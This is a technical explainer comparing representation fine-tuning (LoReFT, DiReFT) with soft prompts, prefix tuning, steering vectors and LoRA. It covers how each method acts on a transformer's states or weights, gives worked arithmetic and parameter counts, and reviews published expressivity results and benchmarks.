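# Representation fine-tuning compared with soft prompts, steering vectors and LoRA

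## What a trained intervention is and where it can act

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning techniques change how a trained language model behaves without retraining all of it. The model's own weights, which number several billion even in a small model, stay frozen. An engineer adds a far smaller set of numbers to the computation and trains only those. These numbers can be vectors placed in front of the input, a vector added to the model's internal states, a correction to those states at a few chosen tokens, or a correction to the weights.

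The methods come from two research traditions. Soft prompts, prefix tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) all appeared in 2021 as less resource-intensive substitutes for ordinary fine-tuning. Steering vectors came out of interpretability, the study of what a network's internal states encode. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers first edited those states as experimental probes and only later to control what a model writes. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) combined the two traditions in 2024 by training edits to internal states for the same tasks as LoRA.

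It is hard to say why some of these methods work better than others. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Why Steering Works* that researchers often study them in isolation, with different objectives and tests. The methods also differ in several ways at once, which is easier to see with the parts of the model laid out.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each one in an embedding matrix that has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's row is its embedding, and the length of the row is the model's width, d. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, takes a width of 4,096 and 32 layers as typical of a model with seven billion weights, and the worked example below uses the same figures.

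Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x and the earlier tokens' vectors)

x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Most models also rescale the vector before each block, a step these formulas leave out. Each block adds its output to what was already there, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its embedding and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and points out that whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of a vector inserted by hand at layer 10, which is still part of the sum when layer 25 runs. "Hidden representation"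 here means the residual-stream vector for one token after one layer.

The feed-forward block treats each token separately. Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens, and it does so through three vectors. For every token, the layer multiplies the hidden representation by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

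a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_head), for j ≤ i

The output for token i is the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight a_ij. Another matrix then maps that sum back into the residual stream. So a token's key affects how much it contributes to later tokens, and its value determines what it contributes. A layer runs many of these attention heads in parallel, each on a small slice of dimensions, often 64 or 128. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's representation into a probability for every possible next token.

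The model processes the whole prompt in a single pass, then generates the response one token at a time, appending each token to the sequence before producing the next. A new token never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Software therefore stores those keys and values in a KV cache and reuses them at every step.

Suppose someone edits the hidden representation of the third prompt token in a 32-layer model, right after layer 20. Layers 21 to 32 then compute that token's keys and values from the edited vector and store them in the cache. Every generated token attends to them from layer 21 upwards, so the edit affects the response even though the generated tokens are not edited themselves. The later prompt tokens also attend to the third one, so their representations change too, and their cached keys and values pass the change on. The first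 two tokens do not change. Editing the third token after layer 32 instead would not affect the response (assuming the prompt continues past that token), because no later layer would compute a key or value from it.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that edits restricted to the prompt work mainly by implicitly editing the KV cache. The model computes such an edit once, while processing the prompt, so it adds essentially no computation per generated token, as Wu points out.

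### Function, positions and layer

*ReFT* (2024), the paper that introduced representation fine-tuning, defines an intervention as a triple ⟨Φ, P, l⟩. Φ is a function with trainable parameters that takes a vector of d numbers and returns another, P is a set of token positions, and l is a layer. After layer l, the intervention replaces the layer's output vector h with Φ(h) at every position in P and leaves the other positions unchanged. Later layers then run as usual on the result. A ReFT method is a set of interventions in which no two at the same layer share a position.

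The set P determines which token positions an intervention edits. A prompt-only intervention edits some or all of the prompt tokens and no generated tokens. A full-sequence intervention edits every prompt token and every generated token as it appears, so it affects the response directly as well as through the cache. The same vector at the same layer can be used for either kind of intervention.

An earlier common framework left out this choice. In *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, He, Ma and colleagues (2021) broke down prefix tuning, LoRA and adapters (small trained modules inserted between layers) along four dimensions: the function that computes the change, the representation it changes, whether the added module sits in parallel or in sequence with the frozen one, and how the change combines with the original. This was an advance because it let them swap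 one ingredient at a time between methods. An appendix to *ReFT* fairly objects that such frameworks have no notion of the token sequence, because the methods they describe modify every token, and the triple fills that gap.

### Five methods, one formula each

A soft prompt is a list of k trained vectors that the engineer puts before the input embeddings:

[x_1, …, x_n] becomes [p_1, …, p_k, x_1, …, x_n]

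Each p is as wide as a token embedding but need not match any word in the vocabulary. The frozen model processes these vectors like token embeddings and computes keys and values for them at every layer. In terms of the triple, this is an intervention at layer 0, at newly added positions, whose function ignores its input and returns a constant.

Prefix tuning skips the embeddings and trains the keys and values themselves, at every layer:

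K becomes [P_K; K] and V becomes [P_V; V]

P_K and P_V are matrices of k rows and d columns, different for each layer. The new positions exist only inside attention, with no residual stream or queries of their own. Papers label these methods differently. He and colleagues describe prompt tuning as the simplification that acts only on the input embeddings, whereas *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) says soft prompting typically trains parameters in each layer, and contrasts this with its own method, which trains a single embedding placed after the prompt. Anyone comparing "soft prompt" results has to check whether a paper's method trains parameters only at the input or in each layer.

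A steering vector changes states that already exist:

h becomes h + αv

The vector v is the steering direction, and the number α, called the steering factor, sets the strength. Researchers can train v by gradient descent or compute it without training. Activation addition, for instance, computes v by running the model on two contrasting prompts and taking the difference between their hidden representations. Either way, the edit is the same for every token and does not depend on h.

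A low-rank edit of hidden states lets the change depend on the state. LoReFT, the main method of the ReFT family, uses

h becomes h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R and W are matrices of r rows and d columns and b is a vector of r numbers. The rank r is the number of independent directions the edit can use. Rh measures where the representation currently lies along those directions, Wh + b gives the trained target, and the edit moves the representation from one to the other while leaving every perpendicular direction as it was.

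LoRA leaves the states alone and changes a weight matrix W₀ inside the model:

W₀ becomes W₀ + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so their product BA has rank at most r. For an input x to a weight matrix, LoRA adds BAx to the matrix's output. He and colleagues describe the original version as acting on the matrices that produce queries and values, though later users have applied it elsewhere. The changed weights apply to every token in the prompt and the response.

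Soft prompts and prefixes add positions, steering vectors and LoReFT change existing states in place, and LoRA changes weights. The last two groups overlap. Xu and colleagues note that adding mv to the output of a linear layer is the same as adding mv to that layer's bias, the constant vector the layer adds to every output. A steering vector applied to all tokens is therefore a very restricted weight update. The equivalence fails when the vector is applied to only a few prompt tokens, since a bias applies everywhere. A prompt-only edit thus differs from a weight change more in which positions it affects than in whether it edits activations or weights.

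### How many numbers each method trains

With a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the counts follow directly from the formulas.

| Method | Arithmetic | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Soft prompt, 10 tokens | 10 × 4,096 | 40,960 |
| LoReFT, rank 8, every layer | 32 × (2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8) | 2,097,408 |
| Prefix, 10 tokens, every layer | 32 × 2 × 10 × 4,096 | 2,621,440 |

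The LoReFT parameter count is for the case where all the edited positions in a layer share one function. If each position has its own function, the count is multiplied by the number of positions. Training the steering factor along with the vector, as Bao and colleagues do, adds one parameter.

The sizes in the table are realistic. Its two largest counts match the shares that *ReFT* lists for prefix tuning (0.039% of the model's parameters) and LoReFT (0.031%) in its comparison on LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights. *ReFT* lists LoRA at 0.826%, or roughly 56 million parameters, about 27 times as many as LoReFT.

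That ratio describes a particular configuration. A rank-8 LoRA update to one square matrix of width 4,096 has 65,536 parameters, and applying it to the query and value matrices of all 32 layers takes about 4.2 million. Reaching 56 million requires a higher rank, more matrices or both. In the same paper's instruction-following comparison, LoRA trains only 0.1245% of the model. Neither LoRA nor the other methods have a fixed size, so any comparison of their parameter counts applies only to the settings chosen for each.

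### Three candidate explanations

If one of these methods beats another on a test, the difference may come from location, parameter count or the training signal. Location means which tokens the method changes, at which layers, and whether it acts on embeddings, keys and values, the residual stream or weights. If location explains the difference, moving an otherwise identical edit should change the result a good deal. If parameter count explains it, methods with the same number of parameters should do about equally well wherever they act, and adding parameters should help until there are enough for the task. If the training signal explains it, the same edit with the same number of parameters should do better or worse depending on the loss used to train it.

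Training works similarly for every signal. It computes how a small change in each added number would alter a score, then adjusts the number to improve that score while the model's weights stay fixed. The signals differ in how they define the score. A language-modelling objective uses example responses and raises the probability of each of their tokens, given the prompt and the response so far. For example, training a vector that makes the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge requires ordinary instructions paired with answers that mention the bridge. Bao and colleagues use 72 such pairs per concept, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A preference objective needs a second answer to each instruction, here one that leaves the bridge out, and raises the probability of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one. Two fluent answers to the same question share most of what makes them good,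 so comparing them focuses training on what separates them. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Ostermann and colleagues summarise it, developers first train a reward model on people's preferences and then optimise the language model against it with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. A reward function usually gives one score per answer, which carries much less information per example than a token-by-token loss, but it can be used where nobody has written an example answer.

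When a comparison changes two of the three factors at once, we can't tell which one caused the difference in score. If the prefix in the table scores higher than the soft prompt, the reason might be that it acts at all 32 layers or that it trains 64 times as many numbers. Lengthening the soft prompt to 640 tokens gives it 2,621,440 trained numbers, the same as the 10-token prefix, but creates another difference in location, because it puts 640 new positions in front of the input instead of 10. Shrinking the prefix to 5 tokens at a single layer matches the 40,960 numbers of the small soft prompt, but the prefix then no longer acts at every layer, which is what made prefix tuning interesting. LoRA and LoReFT are even harder to compare, because they act on different tokens and different components and, in the LLaMA-7B comparison, their budgets differ by a factor of 27.

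The training signal is easier to isolate because changing the loss does not change the form of the edit. Xu and colleagues trained three forms of intervention (a full update to a weight matrix, a LoRA update and a steering vector), each with both a language-modelling and a preference objective. If two runs share a form but differ in objective, the signal is the natural explanation for a gap between them, provided that both were tuned equally carefully. A gap between two forms under the same objective is ambiguous because LoRA trains more parameters than a steering vector at the same site and also computes a change that depends on the input, whereas the vector adds a constant. Input dependence is strictly a matter of neither location nor parameter count, but it tends to come with a higher count because an edit that responds to the state needs matrices. Varying only the rank, with the formula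 held fixed, is the cleaner test of whether the extra parameters matter.

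## Prefix tuning and soft prompts as vectors added to the context

### From written prompts to trained vectors

OpenAI's GPT-3 made prompting popular in 2020 because it could do many tasks from a written instruction or a few examples in its input, without further training. Finding the best wording was harder because words are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps to lower the loss. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang instead trained vectors that didn't have to correspond to words, for every layer of a frozen model. A few months later, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant kept only the vectors at the input. They reported in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) that this simpler method caught up with ordinary fine-tuning as models grew.

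Li and Liang had already tried training vectors only at the input, and scores dropped significantly. They concluded that trained embeddings have more expressive power than written prompts, and that prefixes have more than either. That test changed depth and parameter count together, but their other results suggest that parameter count isn't the only factor. Scores rose with prefix length up to 200 vectors for summarisation but only up to 10 for turning tables into text, and then fell slightly. Scores were also lower when they placed the trained vectors between the input and the output, where the input tokens can't attend to them, rather than before the input.

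### What a prefix does to one attention head

Consider one attention head and one token with query q. Let e_j = exp(q · k_j / √d_head) be the weight of context token j before normalisation, Z_C the sum of these weights, and o the head's output without a prefix. A prefix adds its own keys and values, with total weight Z_P. It changes neither q nor any existing key in that layer, so every e_j stays the same and only the total weight grows. The new output is

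o_new = (1 − λ)o + λp, where λ = Z_P / (Z_P + Z_C)

and p is the weighted average of the prefix's own values.

Suppose two context tokens have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 0. The output is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75. Adding a prefix token with weight 4 and value −1 changes the output to (3 + 0 − 4) / 8 = −0.125, which is halfway between 0.75 and −1 because λ is 4/8. The context tokens' shares of attention fall from 3/4 and 1/4 to 3/8 and 1/8, but their ratio is still 3 to 1.

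The same prefix can affect tokens differently because their queries differ. If another token's query gives the context tokens weights 1 and 3 and the prefix token weight 1, λ is only 0.2 and the output moves from 0.25 to 0.

He et al. (2021) gave this formula and thought it favored prefixes, because a prefix acts on each attention head separately and a head has few dimensions. For a head with 128 dimensions, 128 prefix tokens are enough for a full-rank change to its output, whereas an adapter on the whole attention output of a 4,096-wide model would need rank 4,096.

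*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same algebra. Fine-tuning the query and key matrices can change the 3 to 1 ratio to any other, but a prefix can't change it. With a single prefix token, p is a constant vector, so the head's output can only move towards one fixed point, and the input determines how far. A longer prefix supplies more value vectors to mix, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was split among the prefix tokens in nearly the same proportions for every input, so most of the added flexibility went unused. They suspect a conflict in training, because in their formulation one trained vector determines both the key and the value. Training keys and values separately should remove that conflict.

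*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* tests its theory on very small transformers. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of sequences right. Full fine-tuning on descending order reached 85%, while a one-token prefix scored 0%. The prefix failed because the pretrained head attends to the smallest digits first and the new task needs the opposite. Another model learned four tasks at once (sort up, sort down, add one, add two), but nothing in the input indicated which to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix trained for one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer version, ten-token prefixes reached 93% on sorting and then adding one, a combination absent from pretraining, but only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs.

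That counting task gives the most useful result for comparing methods. In a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA update reached 92% and a 12-token prefix scored 0%, though both had the same number of parameters, so parameter count can't explain the gap. The LoRA update changed only the feed-forward blocks and left every query and key matrix frozen. Any new attention pattern therefore had to come from altered hidden representations in lower layers, which a prefix can also alter, so fixed attention ratios don't fully explain the gap either. A more likely reason is that LoRA computes its change from the token's whole vector, whereas a prefix can only pull the token towards stored values by an amount that attention sets.

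### What changes after the first layer

The ratios stay fixed only within one layer, given the same inputs to that layer. Petrov and colleagues work out what happens in the next one, leaving out feed-forward blocks, residual connections and normalisation. A one-token prefix changes the first layer's output for token i from t_i to (1 − λ_i)t_i + λ_i μ, where μ is the prefix token's value vector. If H combines the next layer's query and key matrices, the attention score between tokens i and j before the softmax is, up to a scaling constant,

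λ_i λ_j μᵀHμ + λ_j(1 − λ_i) t_iᵀHμ + λ_i(1 − λ_j) μᵀHt_j + (1 − λ_i)(1 − λ_j) t_iᵀHt_j

The term μᵀHt_j can differ between context tokens, so the ratios between their weights can change. If it adds 2.2 to the score of the second token in the earlier example, and nothing else changes, that token's weight rises from 1 to about 9 and the ratio changes from 3:1 to about 1:3. A prefix can't add a new comparison between t_i and t_j here, since the original comparison t_iᵀHt_j only shrinks. Full fine-tuning can replace H. Counting copies of a digit requires matching pairs of tokens, which may be why prefixes failed at it.

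According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), prefixes leave context ratios fixed within a layer, but prefixes in lower layers change the queries, keys and values in the layers above. Petrov and colleagues also softened their abstract. In October 2023, they called prefix tuning strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning and said it could not learn novel tasks that need new attention patterns. In the April 2024 revision, they called it "potentially less expressive" and said it may be unable to learn such tasks.

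In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rejected fixed attention ratios as the reason prefix tuning does badly on modern models. They trained 32-token prefixes on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, and extracted the final layer's attention weights. They then removed the prefix tokens and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. This cancels the uniform shrinkage caused by the prefix, so any remaining difference is a change in the ratios between weights, and they found large ones. The evidence is thin, since the comparison uses heatmaps for one input from each of two datasets, but the algebra gives good reason to expect the effect.

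Wang, Chen and colleagues also measured how much tuning changed the model's representations, which is weaker evidence about attention. Pulling different tokens towards p by different amounts changes the representations even when every attention ratio among context tokens stays the same. They used centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of representations match, and treated it as a close approximation of changes in attention patterns. At the 18th layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a LoRA-tuned model scored 0.998 against the original, while prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 tokens scored 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796.

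The two papers explain prefix tuning's failures differently, though their claims about what a prefix can change are compatible. On Petrov and colleagues' account, prefix tuning should fail on tasks that need attention patterns the pretrained model lacks. Labelling emotions is hardly such a task for a seven-billion-parameter chat model. Yet prefix-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 5.6%, where uniform guessing would give 3.6%, so that failure must have had another cause.

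### The trade-off between prefix and input

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the softmax, which makes prefix and context share a fixed total of attention. In the worked example, a prefix weight of 4 against a context weight of 4 gave λ = 0.5. With 100 context tokens of average weight 2, the same prefix has λ = 4/204, about 2%, and barely affects the output. Training could raise the prefix weight to 200, which restores λ = 0.5 on the long input, but λ on the short input then becomes 200/204 and the context barely affects the output. A trained prefix can adapt somewhat because queries differ between inputs, but one prefix could still fit some lengths much better than others.

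Their remedy takes the prefix out of the softmax. It starts by normalising the prefix and the context separately and mixing the two in fixed proportions. An approximation then replaces the exponential similarity between a query and a prefix key with a product φ(q)ᵀφ(k), where φ is a simple fixed function. Now the prefix keys and values enter only through a sum that doesn't depend on the query, so a trained matrix M can take the place of that sum. After dropping the remaining normaliser, they get

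o_new = o + φ(q)ᵀM

Wang, Chen and colleagues call this method PrefixMemory-Tuning. It removes the prefix tokens, keeps the context part of the output at full size, and adds a part that depends on the query through a whole matrix. They tested it with one training example per class and averaged the results over five trials. The tasks were classifying emotions (GoEmotions), sorting Wikipedia abstracts into 14 topics (DBpedia), and answering six-way multiple-choice questions about dates (BigBench). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

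| Method | Emotions, LLaMA2-7B | Topics, LLaMA2-7B | Dates, LLaMA2-7B | Emotions, Qwen2.5-3B | Topics, Qwen2.5-3B | Dates, Qwen2.5-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixMemory-Tuning | 45.2 | 92.7 | 71.2 | 37.3 | 96.9 | 76.6 | 70.0 |
| LoRA+ | 39.4 | 91.9 | 67.8 | 32.7 | 94.4 | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| LoRA | 36.2 | 90.1 | 67.4 | 26.8 | 89.5 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 32.7 | 92.6 | 38.8 | 37.8 | 94.4 | 67.4 | 60.6 |
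| Prefix tuning | 5.6 | 61.3 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 82.0 | 52.0 | 40.6 |

The new method outperforms prefix tuning by 29.4 points on average. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from removing the trade-off, because the method also replaces a list of keys and values with a free matrix. It trains 16.9 million parameters on LLaMA2-7B, about twice the 8.4 million of a 32-token prefix with separate keys and values. A cleaner test would keep the real prefix keys and values and only normalise them separately. LLaMA-Adapter, an earlier method, has that design. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes it as using a gate to set the size of the prefix's contribution while leaving the context weights unchanged. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't thoroughly tested their design choices one at a time and call the method a proof of concept.

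Expressive power also doesn't seem to limit most of the scores in the table. Full fine-tuning can represent anything LoRA can, yet it averages slightly lower, so with 6 to 28 training examples the outcome depends heavily on how training goes. LoRA+ differs from LoRA only in using different learning rates for its two matrices, yet it closes 4.8 of the 8.1 points between LoRA and PrefixMemory-Tuning. The same low score could come from a prefix that trained poorly or from one that can't represent the solution. Parameter count seems to matter little within LoRA. On LLaMA2-7B, rank 8 did about as well as rank 32 on all three tasks with a quarter of the trained parameters.

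The larger experiments leave out ordinary prefix tuning, so they can't settle the question either. After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 50,000 examples to criticise flawed solutions, it scored 62.5% on the Minerva mathematics test with PrefixMemory-Tuning and 23.9% with LoRA. On problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, the scores were 60.0% and 47.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, language-modelling training raised the win rate by 0.76 points with PrefixMemory-Tuning and 0.49 with LoRA. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences between answers, raised it by 4.66 and 3.52 points. The training objective therefore made more difference than the choice between the two methods, although the training data changed with the objective.

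### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Trained vectors have more capacity than words. Using each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 vocabulary tokens in turn as a one-token prompt produces 24,426 distinct completions, while Petrov and colleagues found 46,812 distinct ten-token outputs by varying a single trained vector, without searching exhaustively. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a suitably built transformer can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt. In the proof, the network's weights already contain an approximation of every function in the class, and the prompt selects one. The result therefore has little bearing on networks whose weights come from ordinary pretraining. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), whose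 title is more optimistic than the abstract of their earlier paper, returns to that case.

For a single frozen layer, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues construct two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit. The inputs are [x_1, x_0] and [x_2, x_0], so they end in the same token x_0, and the layer should produce a different target at that last position in each. Let u_1 and u_2 be the attention outputs for x_0 in the two examples without a prompt. Let a_1 and a_2 be the vectors that the frozen feed-forward block maps to the two targets. Attention adds its output to x_0, so a successful prompt must satisfy

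(1 − λ_1)u_1 + λ_1 p = a_1 − x_0

(1 − λ_2)u_2 + λ_2 p = a_2 − x_0

The vector p is the same in both equations because the query comes from x_0 and the prompt is shared. The construction uses x_1 and x_2 for which u_1 and u_2 are perpendicular to each other and to both right-hand sides. Taking the dot product of the first equation with u_1 gives (1 − λ_1)|u_1|² + λ_1 p · u_1 = 0, so p · u_1 must be negative, but doing the same with the second gives λ_2 p · u_1 = 0, so p · u_1 must be zero. No vector p satisfies both equations, so lengthening the prompt doesn't help.

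The experiments used three such datasets, with vectors of width 10. Lengthening the prompt reduced the error only up to a certain length. Fine-tuning the feed-forward block brought the error almost to zero, and a rank-2 LoRA update to that block brought it below 10⁻¹⁰. The prompt fails here strictly because of where its parameters are, since adding more of them cannot make up for being unable to change the feed-forward block.

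The proof works only if the shared token, x_0, has the same query in both examples. After one layer of a deeper model, x_0 has mixed with x_1 or x_2, so the next layer's queries differ and the prefix can affect the two examples differently. The paper leaves a multi-layer version of the construction open. Its result for deeper models requires every attention and feed-forward block to be contractive, meaning that it brings any two inputs closer together. The whole network is then invertible, so no prompt can make two different inputs share an output. Whether an attention block is contractive depends partly on the size of the prompt vectors, which grew steadily during training in the paper's experiments on LLaMA-7B.

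### What soft prompts can adapt: the coin experiments

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the limits of prompting in terms of pretraining. If a network learns to predict sequences from many sources without being given the source, the best possible predictor is a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions for all sources, weighted by how probable each source is given the tokens so far. A prompt acts as extra evidence about the source. It can make one source nearly certain, but it generally can't rule out all but two, and it can't add a source whose behaviour is very different from anything in pretraining.

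Genewein and colleagues tested this with coin flips, where they could calculate the optimal predictions. They pretrained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After k heads in n flips, the optimal prediction is that the next flip will be heads with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2).

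One target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, for which the ideal prediction is always 0.2. An exhaustive search found no optimal prefix of six ordinary flips. One head and five tails, for example, come close with an estimate of 2/8 = 0.25, but the flips that follow still change it. A soft prompt of six trained vectors was optimal. It put the network into internal states that real flips don't produce, and it still worked well on sequences of 200 flips, although it was trained on sequences of 50.

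The other target was a mixture, in which each sequence came from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin with equal chance. If six of the first ten flips are heads, the odds favour the 80% coin by 16 to 1, and the probability of another head is about 0.76. The pretrained predictor's formula gives 7/12, or about 0.58. No prefix of ordinary flips can make the pretrained predictor match this target, because its uniform starting distribution always leads to a distribution over coins with a single peak, and the mixture has two. The theory strictly covers only prefixes of real tokens, but soft prompts also failed to reach the optimum. Six trained vectors improved the predictions but fell short of it, as did 25.

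Full fine-tuning and rank-4 LoRA both reached the optimum on the transformer. All the methods minimised the same prediction loss, so the training signal can't explain the difference. Parameter count can't easily explain it either, since 25 vectors of width 128 contain 3,200 numbers and LoRA has about 4,100 if its four matrices are 128 by 128. The limit depends on pretraining. If the pretraining data had come from only two coins, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would have left both coins possible.

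A soft prompt made an *untrained* transformer nearly optimal on uniformly random coins and fairly good on the two-coin mixture, although its predictions worsened quickly beyond 50 flips. This doesn't fit the idea that soft prompts only select skills from pretraining. A soft prompt barely helped an untrained LSTM, however, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a randomly initialised GPT-2 with prefix tuning scored barely better than always choosing the most common label. Coin flips may be an unusually easy case, since attention spread evenly over the flips already computes the fraction of heads.

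### In what sense a soft prompt is an activation intervention

A soft prompt is exactly equivalent to an intervention at layer 0. Prepending the vectors p_1, …, p_k to the input embeddings gives the same computation as prepending k placeholder tokens and replacing their embeddings with those vectors, provided the position encodings are the same.

From layer 1 onwards, the frozen weights determine the hidden representations at the soft prompt's positions. If the soft prompt comes first, these representations and their keys and values stay the same whatever text follows. Such a soft prompt is therefore also a prefix, with keys and values at each layer limited to those the frozen model can produce from k input vectors. Petrov and colleagues point out that many prefixes match no soft prompt. If the trained vectors come after the user's text, they attend to that text, and their deeper representations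 depend on it.

A soft prompt changes the user's own tokens indirectly, through attention. In one head, the new output is o_new = o + λ(p − o), where o is the output without the prompt, p is the output from attending only to the prompt, and λ is the share of attention the prompt receives. A frozen matrix then maps o_new into the residual stream. This resembles a steering vector with a variable strength. Steering adds the same vector αv to every token it is applied to, whereas λ depends on each token's query and on how much other text competes for attention, and the direction p − o depends on what the head was already computing. To fully reproduce a soft prompt, an edit to existing tokens would have to match this change in every head of every layer, which one constant vector generally can't do.

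## Representation fine-tuning as low-rank edits at chosen positions

Representation fine-tuning directly edits the hidden representations of the user's tokens, whereas a soft prompt changes them through attention. The main representation fine-tuning method, LoReFT, comes from an interpretability experiment in which researchers copy part of one hidden representation into another.

### From copying a state to learning one

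Researchers can use an interchange intervention to find out what a hidden representation encodes. They run a model on two prompts and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. Take the prompts "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Louvre is in the city of". If copying the last token's representation from the second run into the first changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that representation carries the information about the city.

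Copying the whole vector also brings along everything else it encodes. A distributed interchange intervention copies only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. If h is the representation to edit and s is the source representation from the other run, the edit is

h becomes h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

The r rows of R are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Rh and Rs give the positions of h and the source s along those r directions, and Rᵀ turns the difference back into a full-width vector. Distributed alignment search trains R so that the swap produces the answer belonging to the second prompt.

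Fine-tuning has no second prompt to copy from, because nobody knows which input would put the model in the right state for a new task. *ReFT* therefore replaces Rs with a prediction made from h itself, Wh + b, and trains R, W and b together on example responses. That gives the LoReFT formula:

h becomes h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Suppose a rank-1 edit of h = (2, 1, 3) has R = (0.6, 0.8, 0), W = (0.5, 0, 1) and b = −1. The component of h along R is Rh = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the target is Wh + b = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The edit therefore moves h one unit along R, to (2.6, 1.8, 3), whose component along R is 3. The third entry stays the same because R has a zero there.

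For a different token with h = (0, 1, 1), the position is 0.8 and the target is 0, so the same trained numbers move it backwards by 0.8 units, to (−0.48, 0.36, 1). A steering vector would move both tokens the same distance in the same direction.

The edit moves a token exactly to its target only because R has unit length. If R were twice as long, (1.2, 1.6, 0), the first token would have Rh = 4 and a target of 3, but the edit would overshoot and take it to (0.8, −0.6, 3), where Rh = 0.

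### What DiReFT drops

DiReFT is a cheaper variant that drops both the orthonormality and the subtraction of Rh:

h becomes h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

Representation fine-tuning can apply LoRA's low-rank product, plus a bias, to hidden representations at chosen positions. LoRA can't act on the residual stream directly because the stream has no weight matrix to modify. The nearest equivalent is LoRA on the matrix that maps attention's output back into the stream.

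At a given rank, DiReFT and LoReFT can make exactly the same edits. The bracket in LoReFT equals (W − R)h + b, so setting W₁ = W − R and W₂ = R in DiReFT reproduces any LoReFT edit. In the example, W₁ = (−0.1, −0.8, 1) gives the first token the same one-unit step. LoReFT can also reproduce any DiReFT edit, because any W₂ factors into a matrix with orthonormal rows and a small r-by-r matrix that W and b can absorb. If the two methods score differently at the same rank, positions and layers, the difference must come from training.

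Orthonormal rows make it easier to split an edit into parts. In a small demonstration, *ReFT* trained four of LoReFT's eight directions on 1,000 examples of completing English text in German, and the other four on 1,000 examples of following instructions. With both halves on, the model answered English questions with lists of advice in German. The paper shows a few sample answers as evidence but reports no score.

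### Choosing positions and layers

LoReFT edits the representations of only the first p and last s tokens of the prompt, so there are only two numbers to choose when setting the positions, and the amount of computation the edit needs doesn't grow with the prompt's length. If a prompt has fewer than p + s tokens, the two groups shrink so that they don't overlap.

Edits at the start of the prompt work differently from edits at the end, because the first few tokens can't attend to the question that follows. The sample prompts for two of the commonsense datasets both begin "Please choose the correct answer to", so the representations of these words are the same for every question. For a given W, editing them therefore gives the same result for every question. With prompts like these, the edits at the start behave much like a prefix that overwrites existing positions.

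The last prompt tokens have attended to the whole question, so their edits can depend on it. The model also predicts the first answer token from the final prompt token's representation, so among prompt edits, only those at that position affect the output without going through attention.

The ReFT team chose the settings by testing LLaMA-7B on 300 examples held out from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They tried from one to eleven positions at each end, ranks from 8 to 64, and either all layers or one of three sets of eight layers. The best LoReFT setting was rank 8 in all 32 layers, with seven positions at each end. Based on this search, they recommend editing several positions, starting with all layers and then removing some, and starting with a low rank. Higher ranks often didn't help, and editing too many tokens could slow training.

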